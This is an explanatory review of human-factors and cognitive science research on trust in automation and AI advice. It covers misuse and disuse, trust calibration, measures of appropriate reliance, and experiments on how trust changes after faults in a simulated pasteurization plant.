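# Cognitive science research on human trust in automated systems

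## What trust in automation means and how it is studied

Researchers who study trust in automation ask when people rely on machines, when they refuse to, and how well their trust matches what the machines can do. They work in cognitive psychology and in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. The research began with pilots, ships' officers and plant operators, whose jobs were changing from controlling a process by hand to supervising a machine that controlled it. It has since spread to car navigation, online shopping and artificial intelligence (AI) that advises people in healthcare, education and business.

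### Misuse and disuse

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers believed it was. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot could not detect the change and kept steering by the estimate. The officers did not notice for more than 34 hours, by the board's count.

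The ship's officers had many chances to notice that the GPS position was wrong. The receiver displayed small letters indicating that it had lost its satellite position. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plot repeated the error. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the place of the grounding. The officer on the last watch did not check it because he regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed. When lookouts told him of unexpected red lights, and later of blue and white water directly ahead, he did nothing. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB concluded that the officers may have thought they didn't need a second source of position.

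In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave this kind of failure its usual name, misuse, which means relying on a machine when one should not. Misuse was only part of what went wrong on the Royal Majesty. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance along with the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on what he was told. For instance, the receiver's built-in alarm lasted one second, and the installer had never connected the external alarm.

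The opposite failure is disuse, which means rejecting a machine that would have helped. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. The example comes from a 1988 book by Shoshana Zuboff, who did fieldwork in three paper mills. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, gives a more mixed picture of the mills. Some operators had come to depend on a computer they did not trust, and others relied on it so completely that they could not recognize a problem on the floor unless it appeared on their screens.

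*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a plainer case of people refusing to use a machine. A bank installed a system for routine credit calculations, and six months later none of the twenty analysts in the department had ever used it. This was disuse in the strict sense only if the system would have improved their work, which the analysts never tested. Their stated reason was that the system encroached on the part of the job that required thought, and doubts about its accuracy played no part. This is a first hint that trust is only one of the factors that affect whether people use a machine.

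### What counts as automation

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used a similar list to divide automation into four types. Each type can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and the bridge of the Royal Majesty had all four.

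| Type | What the machine takes over | On the Royal Majesty |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Sensing and recording data | The GPS receiver picked up satellite signals |
| Information analysis | Combining data and drawing inferences from them | The radar display placed the ship on a map of its planned track |
| Decision selection | Choosing a course of action | The autopilot worked out the correction needed to stay on track |
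| Action implementation | Carrying out the choice | The autopilot steered |

The distinction matters because a fault in one function can reach the user through another. On the Royal Majesty, the fault was in data acquisition, but the officers were looking at a detailed and convincing map. The NTSB wrote that they were, in effect, "sailing the map display."

In AI decision support, an AI system automates the analysis and gives a prediction, recommendation or answer to a person, who decides whether to accept it. A ship's officer overseeing an automated system instead has to notice when something is wrong while the machine carries on by itself. People may not make the same kinds of errors in both situations.

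### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behavior

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. By this definition, the question of trust does not arise if the outcome is certain or if nothing the person cares about depends on the agent.

Other researchers had defined trust as an expectation about what another party will do, or as the state of being vulnerable to that party. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, made it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Lee and See organized these definitions using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behavior. In this framework,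 trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. For example, an officer believes that the GPS has been accurate for years, so he trusts it (attitude), plans to take his hourly positions from it (intention), and does so (behavior).

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance because other factors also affect whether people use automation. For example, an operator might have moderate trust in an automatic controller that can run a pump for her. On a quiet morning she runs the pump by hand because she is confident that she can do it slightly better. At noon two other machines need her attention, so she hands the pump over to the controller. An hour later those machines are running smoothly again, and she takes the pump back. Then a disturbance develops within seconds, and she wants the controller to deal with it but has no time for the several steps needed to engage it. Her trust has been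 the same all day, but someone who saw only the record of when the controller was on would conclude that it had risen at noon and fallen sharply an hour later.

Researchers began studying one of these factors, self-confidence, early. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation at the University of Illinois, reports four experiments on how operators' use of automatic controllers relates to their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. On this view, people compare the machine with themselves, so a rating of the machine alone covers only half of the comparison.

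People can also rely on systems they distrust. A bank data analyst in Zuboff's 1981 paper had little or no trust in the computer system that supplied most of her information. She continued to use it because she could not do her job without it, but she kept parallel records and reworked most calculations by hand. A report took her almost twice as long as it should have. Someone who saw only a log of her usage would take her for a committed user.

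### Performance, process and purpose

What do people base their trust on? Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information:

- **Performance** is what the machine does: how reliable, predictable and capable it has been at the task.
- **Process** is how it works: whether its algorithms suit the situation and whether the user can understand them.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended.

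The scheme was adapted from research on trust between people, where Mayer and colleagues had named ability, integrity and benevolence as the bases of trust. People also infer one basis from another. For example, they take a long run of good performance as a sign of a sound process, and use what they know of a device's purpose to judge how well it will perform. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases but can be volatile when it rests on only one.

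The Royal Majesty case shows how such an inference can fail. The officers had ample evidence about the system's performance but knew too little about its process. They seem to have relied on an alarm that sounded when the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 meters. Once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both figures came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed almost perfectly, and the alarm could not sound however far the ship drifted. The officers would have had to understand the mechanism to know this, because years of good service gave them no evidence of it.

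Trust between people often starts with performance and only later extends to purpose. In a romance, for example, faith in the partner's motives comes last. Trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Lee and See cite an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and had a high level of faith in it before they had seen it do anything. Many people seem to approach new products the same way, although a written description in a laboratory is a much weaker influence than a reputation.

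Lee and See argue that calculation plays a smaller part than one might expect in turning this information into an attitude. People sometimes weigh the evidence analytically, but more often they judge by analogy, assigning the machine to a category or relying on rules and what colleagues say about it. Lee and See give emotion the largest role, because people cannot form a complete model of a complex system and emotion directs their limited attention to the moments when the system violates their expectations. Much of their support for the role of emotion comes from research on gambling tasks, brain lesions and cooperation between people, so for automation it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

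### Can one trust a machine at all?

One objection to speaking of trust in automation is that trust between people centers on loyalty and goodwill, and a machine has neither, nor any intentions toward anyone. On this view, people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge or a clock, but saying that they trust it confuses it with a person.

Lee and See agree that automation lacks intentionality, and they call this a fundamental challenge to applying findings about trust in people to machines. They respond that designers build automation for a purpose, so it embodies their intentions even if it has none of its own. They add that people attribute intentions and motives to machines anyway, and do so more as machines take on human characteristics such as speech.

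Neither reply settles the philosophical question. The first moves the object of trust from the machine to its makers, who may not share a single intention. The company that made the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver designed it to flag its data as invalid during dead reckoning, and assumed that any connected device would read the flag. The company that made the autopilot expected a GPS receiver to send only GPS data, and did not program the autopilot to check. Each company designed its device for a purpose, but the combined system served neither purpose. The second reply offers a psychological explanation of why people talk as if machines had motives, but does not show that they are right to do so.

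Some evidence also suggests that trusting a machine differs from trusting a person. In a study by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, described by Lee and See, participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could delegate control of a pump to either an automatic controller or a supposed human operator. In both cases, the same automatic controller ran the pump. Participants who thought that others saw them as untrustworthy were more likely to delegate to the supposed human, but this belief made no difference to their delegation to the machine. Participants' trust in their partner, whether machine or supposed human, predicted delegation better when the partner was the machine. Lee and See attribute these differences to a lack of symmetry, since people care what a colleague thinks of them but a controller has no opinion of them.

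The dispute matters less for experiments than it may seem. Lee and See's definition requires an expectation, some uncertainty and something to lose, and an operator using an automatic controller has all three. The objection applies more strongly to questions about purpose, because a person who rates a machine's benevolence may be judging the machine, the company behind it, or nothing very definite.

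### Two kinds of experiment

Most of the earlier research used microworlds, which are simplified versions of real systems such as process plants, cockpits or cars. A microworld keeps the essential elements of the system and leaves out enough of the rest to allow a controlled experiment. Participants typically have to keep a process on target and can switch between manual and automatic control whenever they like. The experimenter makes the automation fail at chosen moments. The computer records which control mode is in use, and participants rate their trust at intervals. Researchers can therefore follow trust over hours of experience, through a failure and the recovery after it.

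Microworlds lack the colleagues, procedures, and years on the job that shape people's attitudes at work. This can make a difference. In a study by Riley that Lee and See cite, pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did, and students are easier to recruit. Lee and See also cite field studies of autopilots, ship navigation, and process plants that found trust to be important, so its role is not an artifact of the laboratory. It is harder to determine how large its effects are outside the laboratory.

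Research on AI decision support mostly uses a different design, the judge-advisor system, in which the participant is the judge and the machine is the advisor. The participant answers a question, sees the machine's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured, case by case, whether people relied on AI when it was right and not when it was wrong. Twenty used a sequential procedure like this, and only four showed the advice together with the question. Some used both.

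A great advantage of this design is that every case has a correct answer and a record of what the participant thought before seeing the advice. But users of a real system often see its answer at once, and having to commit to an answer first may change how participants treat the advice. The experiments also rarely involve experts (20 of the 22 studies recruited novices). Seven of the studies used a simulated AI, which lets the experimenter control its errors but may produce errors unlike those of a real model.

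### Ratings, agreement and switching

Human-factors researchers have usually measured trust by asking people about it and comparing their answers with records of when they used the automation. In a common questionnaire, published by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury in 2000, people rate twelve statements, some about trust and some about suspicion, on a seven-point scale. Researchers in human-computer interaction also use questionnaires, but those who study AI advice now put more weight on behavior. Raees and Papangelis's review included only studies with behavioral measures, and 20 of its 22 studies also collected subjective ratings.

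Ratings are the most direct way to measure an attitude, and behavioral data cannot replace them. But they do not reliably predict what people will do. One questionnaire measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. In a 1993 experiment by Indramani Singh and colleagues, which Lee and See cite, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures in one condition and low scorers detected 18.7 percent, although high scorers would be expected to miss more. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, and say this needs testing.

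A second difficulty is interpreting the scores. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to attach meanings to scores on a current questionnaire, the Human-Computer Trust Scale. It has nine statements about a technology's competence, benevolence, risks, and the legal and other safeguards behind it, and the trust score is the average of the answers. The researchers gave it to 938 people in two sets of surveys, one on police use of facial recognition and the other on payment by face. Respondents also picked one of seven phrases to describe their trust, from complete trust to complete distrust. In the payment surveys, scores did not always differ reliably between people who picked neighboring phrases. The differences held up in both sets only after the researchers merged the seven phrases into four.

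The scale can distinguish broad levels of trust but not fine ones. Beltrão and colleagues warn against comparing scores between studies, because scores depend on the context and on what respondents have been shown. In this study, respondents had watched a video of a few minutes and had not used the system. The score also contains no information about how good the system is, and rewording the scale would not change that. Beltrão and colleagues treat complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. This is a sensible general caution, but whether a given level of trust is too high depends on calibration, which is how closely trust corresponds to what the machine can do.

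The two simplest behavioral measures are agreement and switching. Agreement is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the machine's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the machine's answer. (When the answer is a number, psychologists who study advice-taking use a graded version, the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves.)

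How often a person's final answers agree with a machine's cannot alone show how much the advice influenced them, because some of the answers would have matched anyway. For example, two people might each judge 100 cases and end up agreeing with the machine in 80 of them. The first agreed in 70 cases before seeing the advice, then switched in 10 of the other 30, or a third of her disagreements. The second agreed in 40 cases at the start, then switched in 40 of the other 60, or two thirds of his disagreements.

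Switching solves that problem, but measuring it requires an answer given before the advice, so it cannot be used in experiments that show the advice from the start. It also leaves out every case in which the person already agreed with the machine, including those in which both were wrong. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct. If the machine was right in all 40 of the cases in which the second person switched, he did well to listen to it. If it was wrong in all 40, he replaced his own answers with ones that were at best no better, yet his agreement and switching scores would be the same.

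## When trust is well calibrated and reliance appropriate

Agreement and switching rates show how much people rely on a machine. To judge whether they rely on it too much or too little, researchers also need to know how good the machine is. Human-factors researchers usually compare people's trust with the machine's capability, while researchers who study AI advice compare each decision with the correct answer. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

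### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities, an idea they credit to Muir (1987) and Lee and Moray (1994). Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and it can lead to misuse. One of Lee and See's examples is the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it was crashing the plane. Distrust, which is trust that falls short of the automation's capabilities, can lead to disuse.

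Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. For example, a doctor might use two programs that read X-rays and trust them almost equally, even though one is right 95 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. She must then trust at least one of them too much or too little.

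Trust also varies in functional specificity, which is high when a person trusts or distrusts particular functions and modes of a system, and low when they trust or distrust the system as a whole. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot worked as designed, but the position it steered by was wrong. Officers who trusted the bridge equipment as a single system had little reason to doubt one part while the rest was working.

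Temporal specificity describes whether trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability or reflects only its long-run performance. The Royal Majesty's officers trusted the GPS as much after it lost its satellite signal as they had during its years of good service. Their trust may have been well calibrated on average over those years.

### Why matching the average is not enough

The same problem arises with AI advice. Suppose a person and an AI system each make the same 100 two-option decisions. Both are right in 55 cases, only the AI is right in 25, only the person is right in 15, and both are wrong in 5. The AI is therefore right 80 times and the person 70, and they disagree in 40 cases.

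Suppose the person knows that the AI is right 80 percent of the time. Her trust is perfectly calibrated to its average reliability, but that does not settle what she should do when they disagree. If she always follows the AI, she gets 80 of 100 decisions right. If she follows it in 80 percent of the disagreements, chosen at random, she can expect to be right in the 55 cases where both were right, in 20 of the 25 where only the AI was right, and in 3 of the 15 where only she was right. That totals 78, which is worse than always following the AI. If she could pick the right answer whenever either of them had it, she would get 95.

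If she follows the AI in a random 80 percent of their disagreements, to match how often it is right overall, she will make on average two fewer correct decisions than if she always followed it. When they disagree, the AI is more likely to be right than she is, so overruling it at random lowers her chance of being correct. The 80 percent figure is also misleading because it includes the many cases in which they agree. In the 40 disagreements, the only cases where she has a choice to make, the AI is right just 25 times, or 62.5 percent.

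In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derived the expected accuracy of decisions by people who see the AI's recommendations from the start but can't tell right ones from wrong ones. If a person accepts a share *A* of the recommendations and the AI's accuracy is *p*, her expected accuracy is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*). For example, if the AI is right 70 percent of the time and she accepts 70 percent of its recommendations, her expected accuracy is 58 percent. As long as the AI does better than chance, her expected accuracy is never higher than the AI's.

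The same acceptance rate can produce very different results. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, a person who accepts 70 percent of its recommendations can end up with any accuracy from 40 to 100 percent, depending on which ones she rejects. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that the more accurate the AI is, the more of its recommendations she must accept to have any chance of outperforming it. She must accept more than 40 percent if the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and more than 80 percent if it is right 90 percent of the time.

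Whether people can choose well case by case depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognize, from random errors, which follow no pattern. For instance, a program that often fails on blurred scans makes systematic errors, and a doctor can check the blurred scans herself. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow either the person or the AI, whichever is right more often. In the 100-decision example, that means always following the AI and scoring 80.

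### Measuring reliance case by case

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's advice. Like switching rates, both measures require people to answer before they see the advice, and both exclude cases where that first answer matched the AI's.

The first measure, relative AI reliance, is the share of helpful advice that the person accepts. Advice is helpful when the person was wrong and the AI was right, which happens 25 times in the example. The second, relative self-reliance, is the share of harmful advice that the person rejects. Advice is harmful when the person was right and the AI was wrong, which happens 15 times.

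| What the person does in disagreements | Correct decisions out of 100 | Helpful advice accepted | Harmful advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the AI | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Follows it at random 80% of the time | 78 | 80% | 20% |
| Chooses with some skill | 84 | 80% | 60% |
| Chooses perfectly | 95 | 100% | 100% |

In the first three rows, the two percentages add up to 100, as they do for anyone who accepts helpful and harmful advice at the same rate. A sum above 100 means that the person can distinguish helpful from harmful advice to some extent, but not necessarily well enough to outperform the AI. In this example, someone who accepts 80 percent of the helpful advice loses 5 correct decisions that she would have made by always following the AI, so she has to reject more than 5 of the 15 harmful recommendations to do better than the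 AI.

An older scoring method counts all the correct advice that people end up following and all the incorrect advice they end up rejecting, including cases where they agreed with the AI from the start. Raees and Papangelis found this method in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed, and the measures of Schemmer and colleagues in another 10. Under the older method, the person who follows the AI at random has followed 75 of its 80 correct recommendations, or 94 percent, but in 55 of those 75 cases she had already reached the right answer by herself.

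Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical reason to record the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's advice. A doctor who misses a cancer because she abandoned a correct diagnosis on the AI's advice is in a different ethical position from one who would have missed it anyway.

To try out their measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's answer. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation accepted 29.6 percent of the helpful advice and rejected 71.9 percent of the harmful advice.

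The share of helpful advice that participants accepted and the share of harmful advice they rejected add up to 101.5 percent, so they accepted harmful advice almost as often as helpful advice. They seem to have rarely changed their minds, and to have had little idea when they should. This casts doubt on Schemmer and colleagues' view that the second figure was a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. Participants' accuracy was 55.5 percent before the advice and 53.9 percent after it.

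Changes to an interface can also improve one measure of reliance and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to accept helpful advice more often than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples rejected harmful advice less often than people who saw no explanation. A single reliance score could have hidden this trade-off.

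### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

People who accept wrong advice from an AI may be relying on it too often, or they may be relying on it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. Researchers often describe both as relying on AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to separate these two problems.

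They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when its answer differs from her own. Their benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right. The baseline is the score of someone who must follow the same source every time, whichever is better overall. In the 100-decision example, the baseline is 80. The benchmark is 95 if the cases contain enough information to show who is right, and lower if they don't.

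Guo and colleagues add another score between these and the person's actual score, the best that anyone could achieve while following the AI as often as this person does. The person who follows it at random in 80 percent of the disagreements follows it 32 times. At best, she would accept all 25 pieces of helpful advice and only 7 of the 15 harmful ones, for a score of 88, but she actually scores 78. Of the 17 points that separate her from the benchmark, she loses 7 by following the AI too often (reliance loss) and 10 by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

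Suppose that after a training course she follows the AI in only 25 of the 40 disagreements, the ideal number. If she still chooses which ones at random, her reliance loss disappears, but her expected score falls from 78 to about 76. Correcting how often people rely on AI can make their decisions worse if they don't also get better at telling when the AI is right.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations of the AI's answers failed to improve performance because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the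 loss came from following the AI in the wrong cases.

The benchmark in this analysis is optimistic because it treats the experiment's own data as if they showed for certain which answer would be right, which no participant could have known. This makes the discrimination loss look larger than it was. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate supported the same conclusions.

In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. A re-analysis showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by considering their answers. When people in such an experiment fail to outperform the AI, we can't infer much about how well they relied on it, because they had hardly anything to add.

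### When people and AI do better together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often people and AI together outperform both people alone and AI alone. They analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured performance in all three conditions. They expressed the resulting 370 effect sizes in standard deviations to compare different tasks.

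On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Both results also occur in the 100-decision example. The person who follows the AI at random gets 78 decisions right, which is more than the 70 she would get by herself but fewer than the AI's 80.

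The right comparison depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor or a judge to make the decision, what matters is whether AI helps them, and on average it did. If an organization is free to automate the decision, it will want to know whether a person working with the AI does better than the AI alone.

The average combines two kinds of experiment with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent,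 and people with the AI 90 percent.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. Part of the pattern may simply be that people are reluctant to change their minds. That would keep their results close to what they would have achieved alone, which is a disadvantage when the AI is better. But reluctance cannot explain the gains. To get from 81 and 73 percent alone to 90 percent together, people must have followed the AI in many of the cases where they should have.

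Performance also depended on the type of task. When people chose between fixed options, the person and system together performed 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, they and the system together performed 0.19 standard deviations better. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain in creative tasks was not, since it was based on only 34 effect sizes.

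These results apply most directly to AI decision support, because people made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems studied. They average over widely differing experiments, and the factors Vaccaro and colleagues examined left much of the variation unexplained. Most importantly, the experiments are now more than three years old. If the pattern still holds, better AI would move more tasks into the group where people and AI together do worse than the AI alone, unless people also get better at recognizing its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives little sign of such improvement, since people in its experiment overrode wrong AI advice in about 40 percent of cases, with or without explanations.

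### Do trust and capability share a scale?

To judge calibration, researchers must compare trust with the machine's capability, but they measure the two in different units. A questionnaire might produce a trust score of 5 out of 7 for a machine that is right 80 percent of the time in tests. Those numbers alone don't show whether trust is too high, too low or right. Lee and See draw calibration as a graph with capability on one axis, trust on the other and perfect calibration along the diagonal, but the graph doesn't determine which trust score corresponds to 80 percent.

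Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate people's trust. They included only studies that matched trust to capability in some way, but a study could qualify by assuming, for example, that people should trust a highly reliable system more than an unreliable one. Such a study tests only whether trust moves in the right direction, so a person who trusted both systems far too much would still pass if she trusted the better one slightly more. Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that the way researchers measure calibration often limits what they can say about the effects of their interventions.

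One solution is to ask people how often they think the machine is right. This puts trust and the machine's accuracy on the same scale, but it measures only a belief about performance, and trust also rests on other things. Another solution is to measure behavior instead of asking for ratings, but behavior and ratings don't measure the same thing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their reports explained only about 18 percent of the variation in how often they did so.

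The objection is a good reason to doubt any claim that a particular trust score is too high. It applies less to resolution, because researchers can check whether trust rises and falls with capability without knowing which score is correct. It does not apply to the measures of Schemmer and colleagues or Guo and colleagues, which compare decisions against correct answers and don't use trust scores.

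### Is trust the right target?

Benk and Sokol raise a broader objection in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026). They argue that the focus on calibrating trust gets in the way of aligning people and AI with each other, by which they mean working out together what is uncertain in a decision and how to deal with it.

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail in heavy fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true, and she takes it. But the path has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. The advice was right and she was right to believe it, but we can conclude little from this about whether she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker. Accepting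 a recommendation is a way of delegating a decision, and Benk and Sokol point out that delegation is only one of several ways to handle uncertainty.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful in what decision theorists call small worlds, where the options, the possible outcomes and the person's goals are all known. Many real decisions are large-world problems, in which some of these are unknown or unknowable. There may be no correct answer against which to judge the AI. The AI may also change what the person wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol apply the same criticism to the framework of Guo and colleagues, which they think works only when the decision problem is already settled.

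The hiker's case is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The tool was reliable about distance, but she relied on it for a decision that also depended on shelter and safety. Lee and See already have a term for what her trust lacked, which is functional specificity. A designer could address this mistake by making clear what the tool does and does not take into account.

The argument is stronger for personal and moral advice, the subject of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), because such advice may have no single right answer. When it doesn't, researchers can't sort advice into helpful and harmful, so they can't calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' measures. Benk and Sokol propose judging how people decide instead, but they offer no experiment or measure of their own. They also concede that few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it.

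Their claim is also narrower than their title suggests. They argue that researchers use calibration as a general standard without checking whether its assumptions hold, not that trust is irrelevant. For a program that reads X-rays, later tests can often show whether the program or its user was right, and researchers can count the cases as in the 100-decision example. For a chatbot that advises someone on whether to leave a marriage, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

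## How trust changes with experience

Calibration compares trust with capability at one moment, but both can change. A new user has little evidence of what a machine can do, and a machine that has worked well for years can develop a fault. Much of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant.

### The pasteurization plant

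In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Cooler milk returns to the first vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the first vat run empty, which would shut down the plant. She can type in the pump's flow rate herself or leave it to an automatic controller, which matches the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk.

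Muir and Moray reported two experiments with this plant, using fewer than twelve engineering students, in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Jieun Lee later rebuilt the plant and described the design in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). The pump could deliver exactly the flow that the operator or the controller requested, always deliver too much, or miss by a random amount. Its display could also be accurate, always too high, or randomly wrong. Together these gave nine versions of the plant, and each operator ran all nine. Operators rated their trust in the pump, as well as its competence, predictability and dependability, by marking a line that ran from "none at all" to "extremely high."

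Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the pump seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who distrusted one function of the pump also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component of the same plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it.

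Muir and Moray also found that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. This may be because the errors they studied were permanent features of each plant, so operators had little left to learn after running it a few times. John Lee and Moray ran their experiments later but published first, in 1992 and 1994. In their experiments, faults appeared during the session, some briefly and some continuously. In the first of the four experiments in Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, both kinds of fault affected trust over several trials. According to Jieun Lee, trust in the 1992 experiment was lowest when a fault first occurred and then partly recovered even if the fault continued, but it did not return to its earlier level. Operators may have learned to work around the fault.

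### Why trust lags behind the machine

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the trust ratings. As Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, summarize it, trust depended on the plant's current performance and the size of the current fault, but also on recent performance, recent faults and recent trust. In words, the equation has this form:

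trust now = *a* × previous trust + *b* × current performance + *c* × previous performance + *d* × current fault + *e* × previous fault + random variation

The letters *a* to *e* are weights estimated from the data. Because previous trust is part of the equation, a fault continues to affect trust after it ends. Faults also have their own terms, separate from performance, so the equation allows a fault to lower trust even if it doesn't affect how much milk the plant produces. This fits Muir and Moray's finding about harmless errors.

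A simpler equation shows how the lag works. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Suppose that

trust now = 0.7 × previous trust + 0.3 × current performance

and that trust and performance both start at 0.9. A fault then cuts performance to 0.3. On that trial, trust falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The table compares a fault that lasts for one trial with one that continues.

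| Trial | Performance, one fault | Trust, one fault | Performance, lasting fault | Trust, lasting fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

After the single fault, the machine works perfectly again on trial 2, but trust has not fully recovered by trial 5. With the lasting fault, trust moves toward 0.3 but stays well above it for several trials. The same operator would therefore, for a while, trust a repaired machine too little and a failing machine too much, even though she uses all the evidence she sees.

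The lag also has a benefit when performance varies at random from one trial to the next, because an operator who averages over several trials estimates the machine's reliability better than one who reacts only to the latest. It is a drawback when the machine's capability really changes. The simple equation also doesn't reproduce all of the plant results. For example, it predicts that trust falls steadily during a lasting fault, but the operators regained some trust while the fault continued.

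### Trust minus self-confidence

Operators compare a machine with themselves, so researchers predict whether operators will use it by subtracting their self-confidence from their trust in the machine. If an operator rates her trust in an automatic controller at 0.6 and her confidence in her own manual control at 0.4, researchers would predict that she will use the controller. They would predict manual control if she rated her confidence at 0.8 instead.

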